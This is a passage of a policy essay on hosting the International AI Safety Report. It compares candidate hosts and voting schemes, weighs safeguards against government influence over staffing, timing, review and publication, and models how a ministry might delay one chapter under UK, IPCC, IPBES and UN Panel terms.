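The UK has not been an especially stable host either. DSIT lasted just over three years. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that breaking up a ministry causes uncertainty, reduces productivity and can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. Dunlop also notes that the new AI minister has responsibilities in two departments. AISI moved as a unit, which should have protected the secretariat from most of this disruption, but Pouget and colleagues wanted a host with an enduring mandate and long-term resources.

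The "weak" rating for inclusiveness still looks right. China has not joined the network, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes China's ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. Such institutions would make it harder for any of the three candidates to involve both China and the United States. The ratings of the OECD and the International Science Council have not been tested as directly, which is part of why those two bodies look preferable.

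### A council of states, and a conference

While governments were negotiating the UN AI Panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed a way to give governments some influence over the panel's report without giving each of them a veto. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no ties to industry or government would write the report each year. A council of 40 member states could amend it only by a two-thirds majority, and any state that disagreed with a passage could add a footnote.

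If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so 14 states could keep a sentence that the other 26 wanted to change. But if the council could not reach consensus on the whole report, approving it would also take a two-thirds majority, so 14 states could block it. Gathering 14 states is still much harder than objecting at the IPCC, where one government can hold up a decision.

The General Assembly did not adopt the council. The Report could borrow the voting rule, but this would give governments new power over its wording. It would also do little to limit the host's control, because the host's staff would still handle the draft before the council saw it. In the Oxford scheme the staff would even gain some influence, since the UN digital office would set the criteria for experts and recommend a list of candidates.

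Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, to take the lead in forming scientific consensus on AI policy. Bommasani calls the Report the best available synthesis of evidence and wants it to keep that role. NeurIPS would help researchers work out what they agree on, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy or how a law should define the models it covers. It could start with a working group, a special category of papers, and debates and surveys at the conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024.

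NeurIPS would be independent of any ministry as the Report's host, but it depends heavily on funding from the AI industry. Bommasani acknowledges this dependence and thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage it. The experiments on health research suggest that the public may mind a company's involvement more than a government agency's. It might be better for the Report to use the conference's surveys and debates as evidence than to have NeurIPS as its host.

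### Safeguards and their costs

The Report could also stay with AISI on stricter terms. A report produced by one country can still have international influence. Pouget and colleagues cite the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the UK government commissioned and published in 2006. The UN used the review without having any formal link to it. Most of the safeguards below would also be useful with a different host.

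An accountability clause like the one at IPBES would limit the host's power over staff and timing. The UK would keep control of pay, leave and discipline, but the staff would take instructions about the Report only from its chair, or from a small committee of the advisory panel. The clause would help an official refuse a minister's request, but it would not stop a hiring freeze, and it might make the host less willing to pay for people it can't direct. Staff would also spend time working out which of their two sets of managers decides a particular question. In Britain, where civil servants work for ministers, the clause would probably be only a political promise unless Parliament passed a law.

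Secondments would also limit the host's control over staffing. If officials from Kenya, Japan and Brazil worked alongside the British team, improper pressure would be harder to hide, and the staff would better understand comments from those regions. However, secondees usually depend on their own governments for their next job. An American secondee from a centre that reports informally to the White House might bring in American government influence without reducing the British government's. Countries would also have to pay for their secondees, which favours rich ones, and the secretariat would lose experience each time a secondee went home.

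Splitting the secretariat between two hosts makes it harder for either to change the process alone, from recruitment to review. The present division between AISI and Mila provides some of this protection, but Mila is too close to Bengio, the chair, to act as a check on him as well as on the ministry. An office at the OECD or the International Science Council would be a better second host. Both offices would need the complete file of reviewers' comments, since an office that receives only a summary can't tell what is missing. The split would duplicate work and slow decisions, which is a problem for a report that its writers have to update until the last few weeks before publication.

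Fixing the publication date a year ahead would limit the host's control over timing, particularly if the secretariat also announced the cut-off for new evidence and the review dates. The date should not depend on a summit, because summits can be rescheduled. The main disadvantage of a fixed date is that there may be a good reason to wait, such as a serious error or a major new model. The chair could be allowed to postpone publication, provided that the reason was made public.

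The most direct way to limit the government's control over publication is to take away its ownership of the text. The writers, or a small trust acting for them, could own the copyright and license the text to the UK. The new owner would have to pay for the website and translations and deal with any legal claims. Giving the copyright to Mila would be simpler, but would concentrate even more of the project in the chair's institute. Officials might also give less attention to a report that looked less official.

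A public log of each comment and what the writers did about it would limit a host's influence over the review. Companies and governments might be less frank if they expected their comments to be published, and answering every comment would take the writers a lot of time. The secretariat could reduce both problems by publishing the log after the Report and leaving out names and confidential details.

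A cheaper version would catch the most worrying case, in which staff never pass a comment on. The secretariat could number each comment when it arrives and publish the numbers of those that reached the writers, so that reviewers could check that their own had got through. This would not reveal whether staff had summarised a comment misleadingly.

None of these measures does much to limit control over the report's scope. Pouget and colleagues thought policymakers could endorse the questions a report would cover, while academics kept control of the answers. If the advisory panel endorsed a public outline before the writing began, neither the host nor the chair could drop a subject without other countries noticing. But the panel's nominees, about 30 people, would argue over what to include, and the report would probably be longer.

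### A three-month delay under four sets of terms

Suppose a full edition has a chapter on how well AI companies control their models, and the ministry hosting the secretariat is negotiating with two of those companies over new data centres. The ministry wants the chapter to come out three months later, after the deal, but doesn't want to change its text.

The present UK terms give the Cabinet Office no written right to delay the chapter. But AISI's managers could still delay it by moving two of the staff to other work, or by extending the review because a company had sent its comments late. If the government kept the terms of the 2026 edition, it would own the copyright and could also refuse to release the text.

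The ministry would find it hard to delay one chapter because the Report comes out as a single volume. It would have to hold back the whole edition, probably past a summit, or persuade Bengio to publish without the chapter. Advisers from about 30 countries and organisations would already have a near-final draft, and Bengio's office could tell the press what had happened. A delay of a week or two might go unnoticed, but a three-month delay would probably fail unless Bengio agreed to it. The ministry would have a much better chance of delaying a Key Update.

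Under the IPCC's terms, the host is WMO rather than a ministry. The heads of WMO and UNEP could tell the Secretary to slow down the arrangements for a meeting, but the Geneva staff don't control the draft. The ministry could do more as a member government. It could argue in the plenary for a later date and refuse to join a consensus on an earlier one. Governments have already spent almost three years disagreeing about the current timetable. The ministry would have to do this in front of other delegations, and the delay would affect a whole volume. If it also paid for the working group's technical support unit, it could cut the unit's staff. A determined government could probably cause the longest delay under these terms, but it would also have the most trouble hiding it.

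At IPBES, UNEP could not properly tell the staff to hold the chapter back, because the staff answer only to the plenary on such matters. UNEP could still leave a vacancy unfilled and let the work fall behind. The ministry, as a member, could ask the plenary for more time but would have to persuade other governments. A delay of exactly three months may not be possible, because governments approve the summary at a plenary session, and an assessment that misses one session normally has to wait for the next.

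The UN AI Panel has no host ministry and needs no government's approval, so the ministry would have to work through the UN. The digital office could recall borrowed staff or delay editing and translation. The panel has already avoided one such delay by publishing its September brief unedited. Its next annual report has to be ready for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, so a three-month delay would be obvious. A thematic brief without a deadline would be easier to delay, because the panel relies on UN staff to publish and publicise it. The ministry could also put pressure on the panel without involving the secretariat, by hinting at how it might vote in the 2027 review.

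The UK could close most of the gap in its own terms by adding one sentence to the procedures that lets the chair publish the final text if the government has not done so within, say, 14 days of receiving it. The government already lets anyone republish an edition once it is out, so it would give up little except the power to delay publication.
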